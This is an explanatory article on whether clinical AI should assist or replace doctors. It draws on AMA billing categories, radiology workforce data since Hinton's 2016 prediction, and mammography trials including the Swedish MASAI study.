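# Should AI assist clinicians or replace them? Evidence from medicine and veterinary practice

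## What it means for AI to assist or replace a clinician

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of the work of diagnosing, treating or monitoring patients. Different programs read X-rays and other scans, propose a diagnosis from a written history, set a dose of insulin, or turn a recorded consultation into notes. *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, from the American Medical Association (AMA), describes a 2026 survey in which more than 80% of physicians said they used AI in their professional work, double the share in 2023. Vets use similar software.

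Much of the argument about these tools is over whether the software should help a doctor or vet do the work or do it in their place. Patients want care that is accurate, prompt and affordable. Clinicians want that for their patients too, but they could also lose jobs, pay and skills. An arrangement that gives patients better care may be worse for clinicians, so evidence about its effect on one group does not settle its effect on the other.

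### Tasks and jobs

AI assists clinicians when it informs them or speeds up their work but they still make the decision. It replaces them in a task when it does what a clinician used to do and no clinician does that task for that patient. For example, a program assists a radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) if it circles a suspicious shadow for the radiologist to judge, but replaces the radiologist if it reports the scan as normal and closes the case.

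Both definitions apply to a task, which is a single piece of work, such as reading one scan. A job is all the tasks an employer pays one person to do. It is easy to confuse the two, but the answer for a task can differ from the answer for the whole job.

Suppose a hospital has two radiologists read every chest scan separately and then settle any disagreement. If it gives the second reading to software, the software replaces a person at that task. For the radiologist who does the first reading, the software is closer to an assistant, because she can compare her answer with the program's. The radiologist who did the second readings also performed biopsies, met surgeons and trained juniors. The software helps him with his job if the hospital gives him the freed hours for that other work, but it replaces him if the hospital cuts his post. You can't predict which the hospital will do from the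 program's accuracy.

The AMA has had to draw finer lines for billing. It maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes with which US doctors report their services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts medical software by what it puts out. "Assistive" has a narrow meaning there: the software supplies relevant data but no score and no conclusion, and a physician must interpret the result. "Augmentative" software derives something new, such as a risk score, and still leaves the conclusion to others. "Autonomous" software interprets the case without a physician's involvement at the time, at one of three levels:

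- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician accepts or rejects it.
- **Level II:** the software prepares an action and gives a physician a reasonable chance to cancel it, for instance through an alert.
- **Level III:** the software starts the action itself and continues until a physician steps in.

By the plainer definitions above, Level I is assistive, whatever its label, because a physician decides. Level III replaces the physician for the action in question. Level II is hard to classify because the same software can be used by a doctor who reads every alert and decides, or by one who lets the alerts expire without deciding.

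These categories are already used in practice. When the CPT panel first considered the taxonomy in 2021, there was one AI-classified code. The panel has since accepted 43, in fields from cardiology to insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

### The professional position

The main US medical bodies want AI to assist clinicians. The American Medical Association's policy-making House of Delegates uses the term "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to stress that the software should enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. The American College of Physicians (ACP 2024), the society of specialists in internal medicine, recommended in a policy paper that AI in clinical decisions be "limited to a supportive role".

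In June 2026 the AMA's delegates extended this to software that acts by itself. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that they told the association to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work within a physician-led team and under the treating physician's direction.

In August 2026, the AMA accepted in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* that some clinical work will move to other staff, to patients and to technology. "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," it wrote. It wants physicians to keep certain responsibilities, including clinical judgment and human connection. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, made a similar distinction in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, telling Axios that he did not think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was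 the practice of medicine.

*AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the AMA published a framework requiring evidence before AI agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves, are given clinical authority. In November the AMA announced, in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, a policy that rules out licensing software as a physician. The two policies are compatible if clinical authority is granted for specific tasks, because a program could then be authorised to do one task on the strength of good trials without being licensed as a physician.

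### Three claims in one

The professional position bundles together three claims that need different kinds of support.

One claim is that a clinician and an AI together give better care than either gives alone. When the AMA passed its first AI policy in 2018, its board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician" could outperform either alone. This is a factual claim that may hold for some tasks and not others, and may stop holding as software improves. Emanuel and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, already reject it for cognitive work such as diagnosis. The AMA's survey offers it only weak support. More than three-quarters of physicians said that AI improved their ability to care for patients, but that is their opinion of their own work, not a measure of patient outcomes. Henry reports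 that the AMA's own science council considers AI's full long-term effect on those outcomes undetermined.

A second claim is that clinicians' jobs deserve protection. Medical bodies rarely say this outright, but their statements show the concern. In June, the AMA's delegates asked for a study of AI licensing and its "potential impact on the profession and the patient-physician relationship", a phrase that combines two different interests. On October 1, 2026, the AMA, the ACP and four other societies issued a *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). According to Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed than doctors*, they objected that casting AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise. That objection concerns the profession's standing, which is a separate matter from whether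 AI is in fact better informed. The AMA exists to represent physicians and can properly defend their interests, but it should argue for protecting jobs separately from protecting patients.

One reason for keeping clinicians in practice does concern patients. Deskilling means losing a skill by relying on a machine to exercise it. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the ACP warned in an August 2026 ethics paper that deskilling threatens trainees and less experienced physicians in particular. The ACP had already asked in 2024 that physicians stay able to make decisions without AI in case it becomes unavailable. This is a reason for clinicians to keep practicing their skills, but it doesn't by itself justify keeping the same number of posts.

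The remaining claim is that a person must answer for the decision, but this would not require a clinician to make every decision. The ACP argues in its ethics paper that AI cannot be accountable to patients, and the AMA has proposed a liability framework that calls for clear accountability. The director of a hospital laboratory, however, answers for thousands of blood counts that a machine produced and no doctor looked at individually. Level III software in the AMA's taxonomy works on similar terms, with a physician who reviews its performance over many actions.

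A doctor who approves 200 AI reports in a day is responsible for all of them but may have decided very few. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this more likely. A doctor's signature is therefore poor evidence that anyone thought about the case, even though it establishes who is responsible.

So one of these claims can be true while another is false. If software alone were more accurate than a doctor using it, the claim about care would be false for that task, but a hospital might still want a named person to answer for the results. If the doctor with the software did best, patients would benefit, but the hospital might still need fewer doctors.

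### Measuring accuracy

To test the claim about care, researchers often compare AI alone with a doctor-AI team. With AI alone, someone uses the software's answer without a clinician reviewing the case. In a doctor-AI team, a clinician sees the software's output and gives the final answer. For scans and similar tests, researchers report sensitivity, the share of abnormal cases that a reader flags, and specificity, the share of normal cases that a reader calls normal.

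In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 100 show disease. A radiologist flags 90 of the 100, so her sensitivity is 90%. She calls 855 of the 900 healthy scans normal, a specificity of 95%, and raises 45 false alarms. A program flags 95 of the diseased scans and calls 810 of the healthy ones normal, so its sensitivity is higher, at 95%, and its specificity is lower, at 90%. The program finds five more sick people than the radiologist but raises 45 more false alarms.

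Which reader is better depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms do, and on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were ill, the program would find nine or ten of them and send 99 healthy people for further tests. Somebody has to carry out those tests, so a tool meant to save labour can also create it.

### What faster work does to jobs

The number of clinicians a practice needs depends on how many patients come and how much time each one takes. Suppose a practice employs ten doctors and each patient takes 60 minutes of a doctor's time, including 24 minutes for reading test results. If AI halves the reading time, each patient takes 48 minutes, or 20% less, and eight doctors can see the same number of patients. Economists call this fall in demand for workers when a machine takes over some of their tasks the displacement effect.

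The tool in this example is assistive because the doctors still read every result and make every decision, yet two of them are no longer needed. A substitutive tool that took over the reading would cut the time to 36 minutes, and six doctors would be enough. In this calculation, the two kinds of AI differ only in how many minutes they save.

For all ten doctors to stay busy, the number of patients must rise by 25%. A 20% rise would be too small because each extra patient also takes only 48 minutes. In general, if AI saves a share *s* of the labour per patient, the number of patients must grow by 1/(1 − *s*) − 1. This is 25% when *s* is 0.2 and 67% when *s* is 0.4, as with the substitutive tool.

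Whether the extra patients come depends on how demand responds. Demand is elastic when it grows by a larger percentage than the price or the waiting time falls. If doctors' time were the practice's only cost and it passed on the whole saving, its prices would fall by 20%, and only elastic demand could bring in 25% more patients. Growth of 22% would also count as elastic, but it would leave the doctors slightly underused. If doctors' time makes up only half of the bill, prices fall by just 10%, and demand still has to grow by 25%.

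Where patients pay nothing at the point of care, waiting times limit demand in place of prices, and a long queue means people are ready to fill any hours that AI frees. The effect on demand also depends on the service. People may well have a nagging knee looked at sooner if it is cheap and quick, but a lower price does not lead people to have their appendix removed.

Technology can also create new tasks for workers, which raises demand for them and can offset the loss. This is called the reinstatement effect. The most obvious new task here is checking the software, which includes reviewing its output, following up its false alarms and correcting its mistakes. If checking takes six minutes per patient, the saving shrinks from 12 minutes to six, and the practice needs only 11% more patients to keep everyone.

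| Checking time per patient | Doctor's time per patient | Change in labour per patient | Patients needed to keep ten doctors busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 minutes | 20% less | 25% more |
| 6 minutes | 54 minutes | 10% less | 11% more |
| 12 minutes | 60 minutes | No change | The same number |
| 18 minutes | 66 minutes | 10% more | 9% fewer |

The jobs survive in the lower rows because checking takes up the time the software saves. At 12 minutes of checking, care is no quicker than before and costs at least as much, so patients benefit only if the software and the checking together make it more accurate. Other new tasks, such as longer visits for difficult cases, would employ doctors and benefit patients directly. Some economists want to steer AI towards tools that create such work.

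Another assumption in the table is that doctors do the checking. A practice that gave those six minutes to a lower-paid technician would need more staff time but still only eight doctors for the same patients.

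## Radiologists' jobs since the 2016 prediction that AI would replace them

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Neural networks had become good at recognising images, and Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that they would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic's fuller quotation includes his caveat that it might take ten, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already". In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that Hinton also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down.

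The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the prediction in Hinton's remark from the advice. Hinton predicted that software would diagnose from images, so no person would need to do that task. His advice was about the whole job, and it followed only if he was also right about what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and who may report them, all of which were outside his expertise in neural networks.

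### What happened to the jobs

The ten years have passed, and the US has about 10% more radiologists than it had in 2016, according to Christoph Herpfer, a health economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026, one recruitment site listed 7,469 open posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to rise by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN article reposted by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab.

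Some reports of a shortage concern imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, rather than radiologists, the subject of Hinton's prediction. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, presents the prediction alongside a shortfall of 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Radiologists' pay has risen too, though the published figures differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives an average of $571,000 for 2025, from a survey by the medical news site Medscape. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Deena Mousa in Works in Progress, gives $520,000. Both figures appear to be for 2025, but they probably describe different years. Medscape's average was 9% higher than the year before, which puts the earlier year at about $524,000, close to Mousa's figure, and a pay survey published in 2025 would normally ask doctors what they earned in 2024.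 Surveys also differ in who answers and whether they count bonuses, so a gap of a few per cent means little.

According to Mousa's essay, radiologists' pay has risen 48% since 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so the real increase was about 10%.

Hospitals also kept training radiologists. The table gives the total first- and second-year residency posts in diagnostic radiology, the usual way into the specialty after medical school. The totals combine figures from AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site.

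| Year | Posts offered | Posts filled | Posts left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 | 19 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 | 25 |

These counts leave out interventional radiology, whose specialists use imaging to guide needles and catheters as they treat patients. Including those posts, Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports a total of 1,478 for 2026, 5% more than the year before.

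A shortage of radiologists is good for their pay but bad for patients. Eight years after the prediction, a doctor in training wrote in The New Republic that some centres had months-long imaging backlogs. The backlogs would presumably have been longer if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

### Why software did not take over the reading

Hinton predicted the software's progress better than its effect on radiologists' jobs. In 2017, a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026, US regulators had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, but a physician still reads nearly every scan.

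AI has not replaced radiologists partly because the tools are narrow. Works in Progress reports that most programs look for a single finding in one kind of image, and that about 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the imaging that US radiologists do. A radiologist reading a chest scan has to check the lungs, heart, ribs and spine, so even a program that detected lung nodules perfectly would leave her most of the work.

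The tools' performance can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from a hospital other than the one that supplied the training images. If the whole drop were in sensitivity, a program that missed five of every 100 sick patients at the original hospital would miss 25 elsewhere. Hospitals use different scanners and record their data differently, and developers tend to train on clear images with undisputed diagnoses. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Among models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from a single hospital. Similarly, mammogram software did well in trials in the 1990s but then disappointed in clinics.

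A narrow AI tool can even add work. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz complains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software slows radiologists down in some ways because they must sort its true findings from its false ones. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (May 2026) found that AI was not yet doing enough to ease radiologists' workload.

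*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 117,063 scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs at a large US health system. Between 2019 and 2022, the system's eight sites introduced an AI program that moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue and marks the suspected clot. A radiologist still signed every report. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the program flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. The data fit two explanations: radiologists may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully.

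Over the same period the number of these scans rose by 16%, and the number each radiologist read in a month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. The time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, and patients' death rates hardly changed. Ten scans a month is a tiny part of a radiologist's work, so these figures don't show that the software doubled radiologists' overall output. If the scan total and the number per radiologist cover comparable months, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month. Each may have read more simply because the hospitals assigned these scans to fewer radiologists. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe what happened and leave the causal analysis for later work.

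The weakness of the tools explains well why AI did not replace radiologists over the past decade. It is less useful for predicting the next decade, because newer models can look for many findings at once, and Mousa acknowledges that a sharp improvement in AI's abilities could change the outlook for radiologists' jobs.

### How much of the job is reading

Many people answer Hinton by pointing out that radiologists do more than read scans. Herpfer argues that if you automate one or two of a doctor's tasks, the doctor spends more time on the others. People who make this argument usually cite a figure of 36%.

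*Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) describes a study in the Vancouver area. In the autumn of 2012, an observer followed 14 staff radiologists at one teaching hospital and two community hospitals for about 154 hours. The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images and 43.8% on procedures, teaching, meetings, supervising scans, consulting other doctors and caring for patients directly. They spent another 12.7% deciding how technologists should carry out the scans doctors had requested, and 7.1% on personal time.

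A reader of Mousa's essay objected that this figure understates how much an ordinary radiologist reads, because much of the remaining time is teaching and procedures, which many radiologists don't do, and the total includes meals. The reader is right about meals, but leaving out personal time raises the share only to 39%. The objection about procedures is stronger. The researchers excluded interventional radiologists to avoid distorting the result, but the diagnostic radiologists they watched did some procedures too. That is becoming less common in the US, where the share of radiologists who do no interventional work rose from a third in 2008 to a half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026).

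Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, estimates that radiologists spend 66.7% of their time performing and interpreting scans, based on an average of the Vancouver results and those of a second study. This estimate is no more reliable than the 36%, because the second study followed a single trainee in brain imaging, who counts for as much in the average as the 14 Vancouver radiologists combined, and because the category includes procedures. The true share probably lies between the two figures and varies a lot between practices.

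In Langlotz's breakdown, communication with patients takes up 0.2% of a radiologist's time, or about a minute in an eight-hour day. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist, told Fortune that a computer can't hold a patient's hand when they are crying, which is a fair point about her branch of the specialty.

Software took over almost no reading in the past decade, so radiologists' jobs would have survived even if reading had been all they did. The share of the job spent reading will matter if software does take over that work. The number of scans would then have to rise by 57% to keep every radiologist busy if reading is 36.4% of the job, or triple if it is 66.7%. These figures use the formula in the previous section and assume that the other work grows in step with the scans.

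The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws a different lesson from radiology. In a remark that Willison reposted in 2025, he said that he knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI, yet their number was growing, so perhaps it is a mistake to think of jobs as bundles of tasks. *Reconfiguring work*, a 2026 paper on the profession, also argues that forecasts built on lists of tasks fall short. Both may be right, but the evidence from radiology doesn't require that conclusion, because beating radiologists on a test set is different from doing the task in a hospital, and hospitals have rarely handed the task over to AI.

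### The growth in scans

Faster reading need not reduce the number of radiologists' jobs if doctors order more scans. Doctors did order more the last time reading became much faster, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s.

A Works in Progress essay cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital, where radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the switch. According to the essay, no radiologists lost their jobs, and the amount of imaging per 1,000 insured patients across the US rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The median wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors asked for more scans because they could get answers sooner, and whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice.

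This is decent evidence that demand for imaging can be elastic, but the productivity and growth figures are not closely comparable. The productivity figures come from one Canadian hospital in one year, while the growth figure covers the whole US over eight years, during which scanners also improved. If every kind of scan had grown by 60%, that would have offset the productivity gain for X-rays but fallen well short of the gain for CT. Use of imaging also doesn't always grow. An older article in Diagnostic Imaging lists falling use and a stagnant job market among the reasons students were avoiding the specialty at the time.

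Hinton now says his main mistake was misjudging demand. He first revised the prediction in May 2025, when he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong on the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He later told Warr (2026), in *Healthcare Is AI's Hardest Test*, that he had misjudged the economics, not the technology. "Healthcare is a very elastic market," he said, and if a health worker could do ten times as much, people would get ten times as much care.

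He gave a further reason that June in the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), saying he hadn't known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of their work on a former student who did not particularly like people and had taken a job in which he only interpreted scans.

This account is too favorable to the forecast, because Hinton gave a date for the technology and has admitted that the date was wrong. It also attributes more to elastic demand than anyone has shown. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but Americans were getting older, and more of them had gained health insurance. Quiroz-Gutierrez also attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make scans cheaper and quicker to produce. That may be so, but if the software has hardly shortened the time it takes to read a scan, it can't have brought in many patients by making readings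 cheaper.

Elastic demand also protects radiologists only as long as each scan needs some of their time. If software did nine-tenths of the work on every scan, the number of scans would have to grow tenfold to keep all radiologists busy, which is the multiple Hinton mentioned to Warr. If software did all the work, no amount of growth would help. Hinton still expects something close to this. In the June interview, he said AI would end up reading nearly all scans, while radiologists would be consulted on a few tricky ones and otherwise do things like discuss treatment. Asked whether there would be fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know for sure.

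### Whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

A less flattering explanation for radiologists' success is that hospitals had no practical way to do without them. Regulators clear most imaging software only for use with a physician who reads the scan, Medicare and Medicaid pay only when a licensed physician does the final read, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover a diagnosis that software makes by itself. If that is why the jobs survived, radiology is a poor guide to what will happen to translators or call-centre staff, whose employers face no such rules. Hinton doesn't generalise from radiology either, and expects AI to replace call-centre workers because demand for their service is much less elastic.

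The rules are certainly part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it, because they require a physician to read scans without requiring the physician to read them slowly. If assistive software had halved the time per scan, hospitals could have followed the rules and still hired fewer radiologists, but they hired more and paid them more.

The billing rules also protect physicians in general rather than radiologists in particular. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) reports that clinicians other than radiologists interpreted 27.9% of imaging studies, including 66.1% of ultrasound scans. An emergency doctor with good software could therefore take over some of a radiologist's reading without a change in the law. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told CNN he worries that hospitals might replace specialist radiologists with primary care doctors because the AI seems good enough.

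The rules also depend partly on how well the software works. US regulators ask for more evidence when no physician will see the scan, because one defect could harm thousands of people before anybody noticed. A program that performs much worse at another hospital would, and probably should, struggle to meet that standard.

Gans draws a more hopeful conclusion. People often call radiologists the canary in the coal mine for AI and jobs. He reasons that if radiologists were losing work, the cause might be something other than AI, but that their success is good evidence that other jobs are safe, because theirs looked more exposed than most. However, their success is evidence about AI's effect on jobs only if AI has been widely used in their work. Software has taken over very few readings, and one 2024 estimate that Mousa cites found that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

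The past decade therefore shows how slowly AI's high test scores lead to changes in hospital practice, and that radiologists' employment and pay can rise while assistive tools spread. It provides almost no evidence about AI that replaces radiologists, because hospitals have barely tried it.

### Signs of change in 2026

The 2026 figures show no sign of a fall in hiring, but students' choices have shifted a little. The APDR, the association of the doctors who run US radiology training, counted 3.8% fewer applicants to diagnostic radiology for 2026 than for 2025, and 15.5% fewer than at the peak in 2023. The latest drop is not unique to radiology, since applicants to all specialties fell by about 6% in the same year. But the total across all specialties was only 2% lower in 2026 than in 2023, so a smaller share of applicants now apply to radiology.

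Fear of AI may partly explain the recent fall in applicants. Reincke worries that talk of replacement discourages medical students, and a New Republic writer knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. But *Recent trends in diagnostic radiology application and match rates* (2026) reports that competition for radiology places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton's remark, and has shown no consistent trend since. According to an earlier APDR notice, the 2025 applicant pool was 15.7% larger than in 2020, so part of the recent fall may be a return from an unusual peak. Hospitals can still fill their posts, since 1,741 people applied for the 1,083 second-year places in 2026. If fear of AI put off many more students, the shortage would worsen and pay would probably rise, which would make the 2016 forecast look even more mistaken.

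Langlotz estimated how much time 15 uses of AI in radiology would each save or add on each task, then combined the results. In his model, AI cuts the hours that radiologists need to work by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Many of the inputs are his own judgment, because nobody has measured them. He regards the results as the upper end of what is likely, since few hospitals will adopt all 15 uses.

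Langlotz concludes that growth in imaging will more than offset the time saved, but his own figures make that look optimistic. If hours per scan fell by 33%, radiologists would need to read 49% more scans to work the same total hours. He notes that the volume of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, and doubling in a decade means about 41% growth in five years. At that pace, radiologists' total hours would fall by around 5%, which the present shortage could easily absorb. At the top of his range for time saved, they would fall by 28%, which might be more than the shortage could absorb.

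Much of the projected saving would come from software that drafts reports for a radiologist to correct and sign. He expects this to make reading about 20% more efficient. Most of the rest would come from letting software close normal cases without a radiologist. He assumes it could do this for 40% of X-rays and half of all mammograms, but expects considerable resistance to the idea.

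## Breast screening where AI replaces a second reader

European breast-screening programmes have tested a smaller step than the one Langlotz assumes. Software takes over some of the readings, but a radiologist still looks at every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast).

Many breast screening programmes have a second reading that AI could replace because they use double reading. Two radiologists each decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and a third reader or a panel settles any disagreement. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (2008) reports that a second reader raised the number of cancers found by 4% to 14% in several studies. By then, double reading was standard in at least 12 European countries, but most US clinics had not adopted it. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671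 mammograms, the first reader alone found 63.7% of cancers and double reading found 73.9%, with almost no change in specificity.

The drawback of second reading is the labour it takes. Only five or six women in every 1,000 screened turn out to have cancer, so nearly all second readings confirm that a normal scan is normal. Radiologists in such programmes interpret hundreds of images a week, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, and the programmes are short of radiologists.

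### The older software that only assisted

In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and software was introduced to assist that radiologist. Computer-aided detection, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for mammograms in 1998, marks suspicious spots, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs follow-up. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001, at an extra $7 a mammogram according to Works in Progress.

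Medicare payment influenced how widely US radiologists used computer-aided detection. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that they used the software on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare raised its payment in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used the software on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

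The software did badly in clinics. Works in Progress describes a study of about 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which adopted the software. Those seven then did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer than before. According to the National Cancer Institute, the researchers estimated that for each extra woman diagnosed because of the software, clinics falsely recalled 156 women and did unnecessary biopsies on 14.

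That study covered the software's early years, when radiologists were still learning to use it and most mammograms were on film. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked at 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without, though Lehman and colleagues warn against overinterpreting a subgroup result.

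One reason for the failure is the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, at best, the software would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has to dismiss thousands of marks for each useful one will probably dismiss some useful ones too.

Automation bias also contributed. In a 2004 experiment described in Works in Progress, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers in a set of films, while another group reading the same films without the marks found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, and many of the doctors seem to have assumed that unmarked films showed no cancer.

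Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. By then the US had been spending more than $400 million a year on the assistive tool. Doctors still made every decision when using it, and it had no measurable benefit for patients.

The same kind of software looked better as a replacement for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports an English trial of 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both by two readers and by one reader with software. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with the software found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. But Works in Progress cites a body of research in which computer aids raised recalls without finding more cancer, while a second human reader found more cancer with slightly fewer recalls.

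Newer programs, which learn from large collections of mammograms, seem to assist radiologists better. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a Korean study with one radiologist per scan, in which the cancer detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. The American failure was therefore probably due to those particular programs and how people used them, and is weak evidence against AI assistance in general.

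### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on replacing readers comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings.

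The full results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. The table combines them with the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same women.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

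The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some are cancers that the readers missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

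Before the trial, the researchers decided to call AI support "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly met that standard. This is good evidence that the new arrangement isn't much worse than two radiologists, but only a hint that it prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further than the data in saying that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

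The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but much of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from a fall in interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872. With the published rates, these imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 afterwards in the AI group, against 262 and 93 in the other. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next one. Even if interval cancers hadn't fallen, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78%.

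The value of finding those extra cancers depends on what would have happened to the women otherwise. Some of the cancers would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that finding the extra cancers was beneficial because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which are more often harmless, and this supports the panel's view. But harmless cancers are usually small too, so the panel's argument isn't conclusive. Fewer cancers at the women's next screening would be better evidence.

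### Why both sides can cite it

The interim results, from the first 80,033 women, showed 44% fewer readings in the AI group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 1.5% of women in each group had false alarms at that stage.

For 100,000 women, double reading takes 200,000 readings. A 44% cut leaves about 112,000. Since every woman still needs one reading, 100,000 of those are first readings and only about 12,000 are second ones, so the software removed roughly 88% of second readings. (The sum leaves out the work of settling disagreements.)

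The software assisted the first reader and replaced the second, so people who want AI to assist doctors and people who want it to replace them can both rightly cite this evidence. A radiologist still saw every scan, patients did at least as well, and radiologists had 88,000 fewer readings to do.

Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase the number of cancers found, so the extra detections presumably came from AI assistance and the savings from replacing the reader. MASAI had no group in which two radiologists read every scan with AI as well, so it can't show what patients lost, if anything, when the second reader was removed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, added AI as an independent third reader and found that combination superior to two radiologists alone. If that holds up, the most accurate arrangement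 keeps both radiologists, and the reason to drop one is to save labour.

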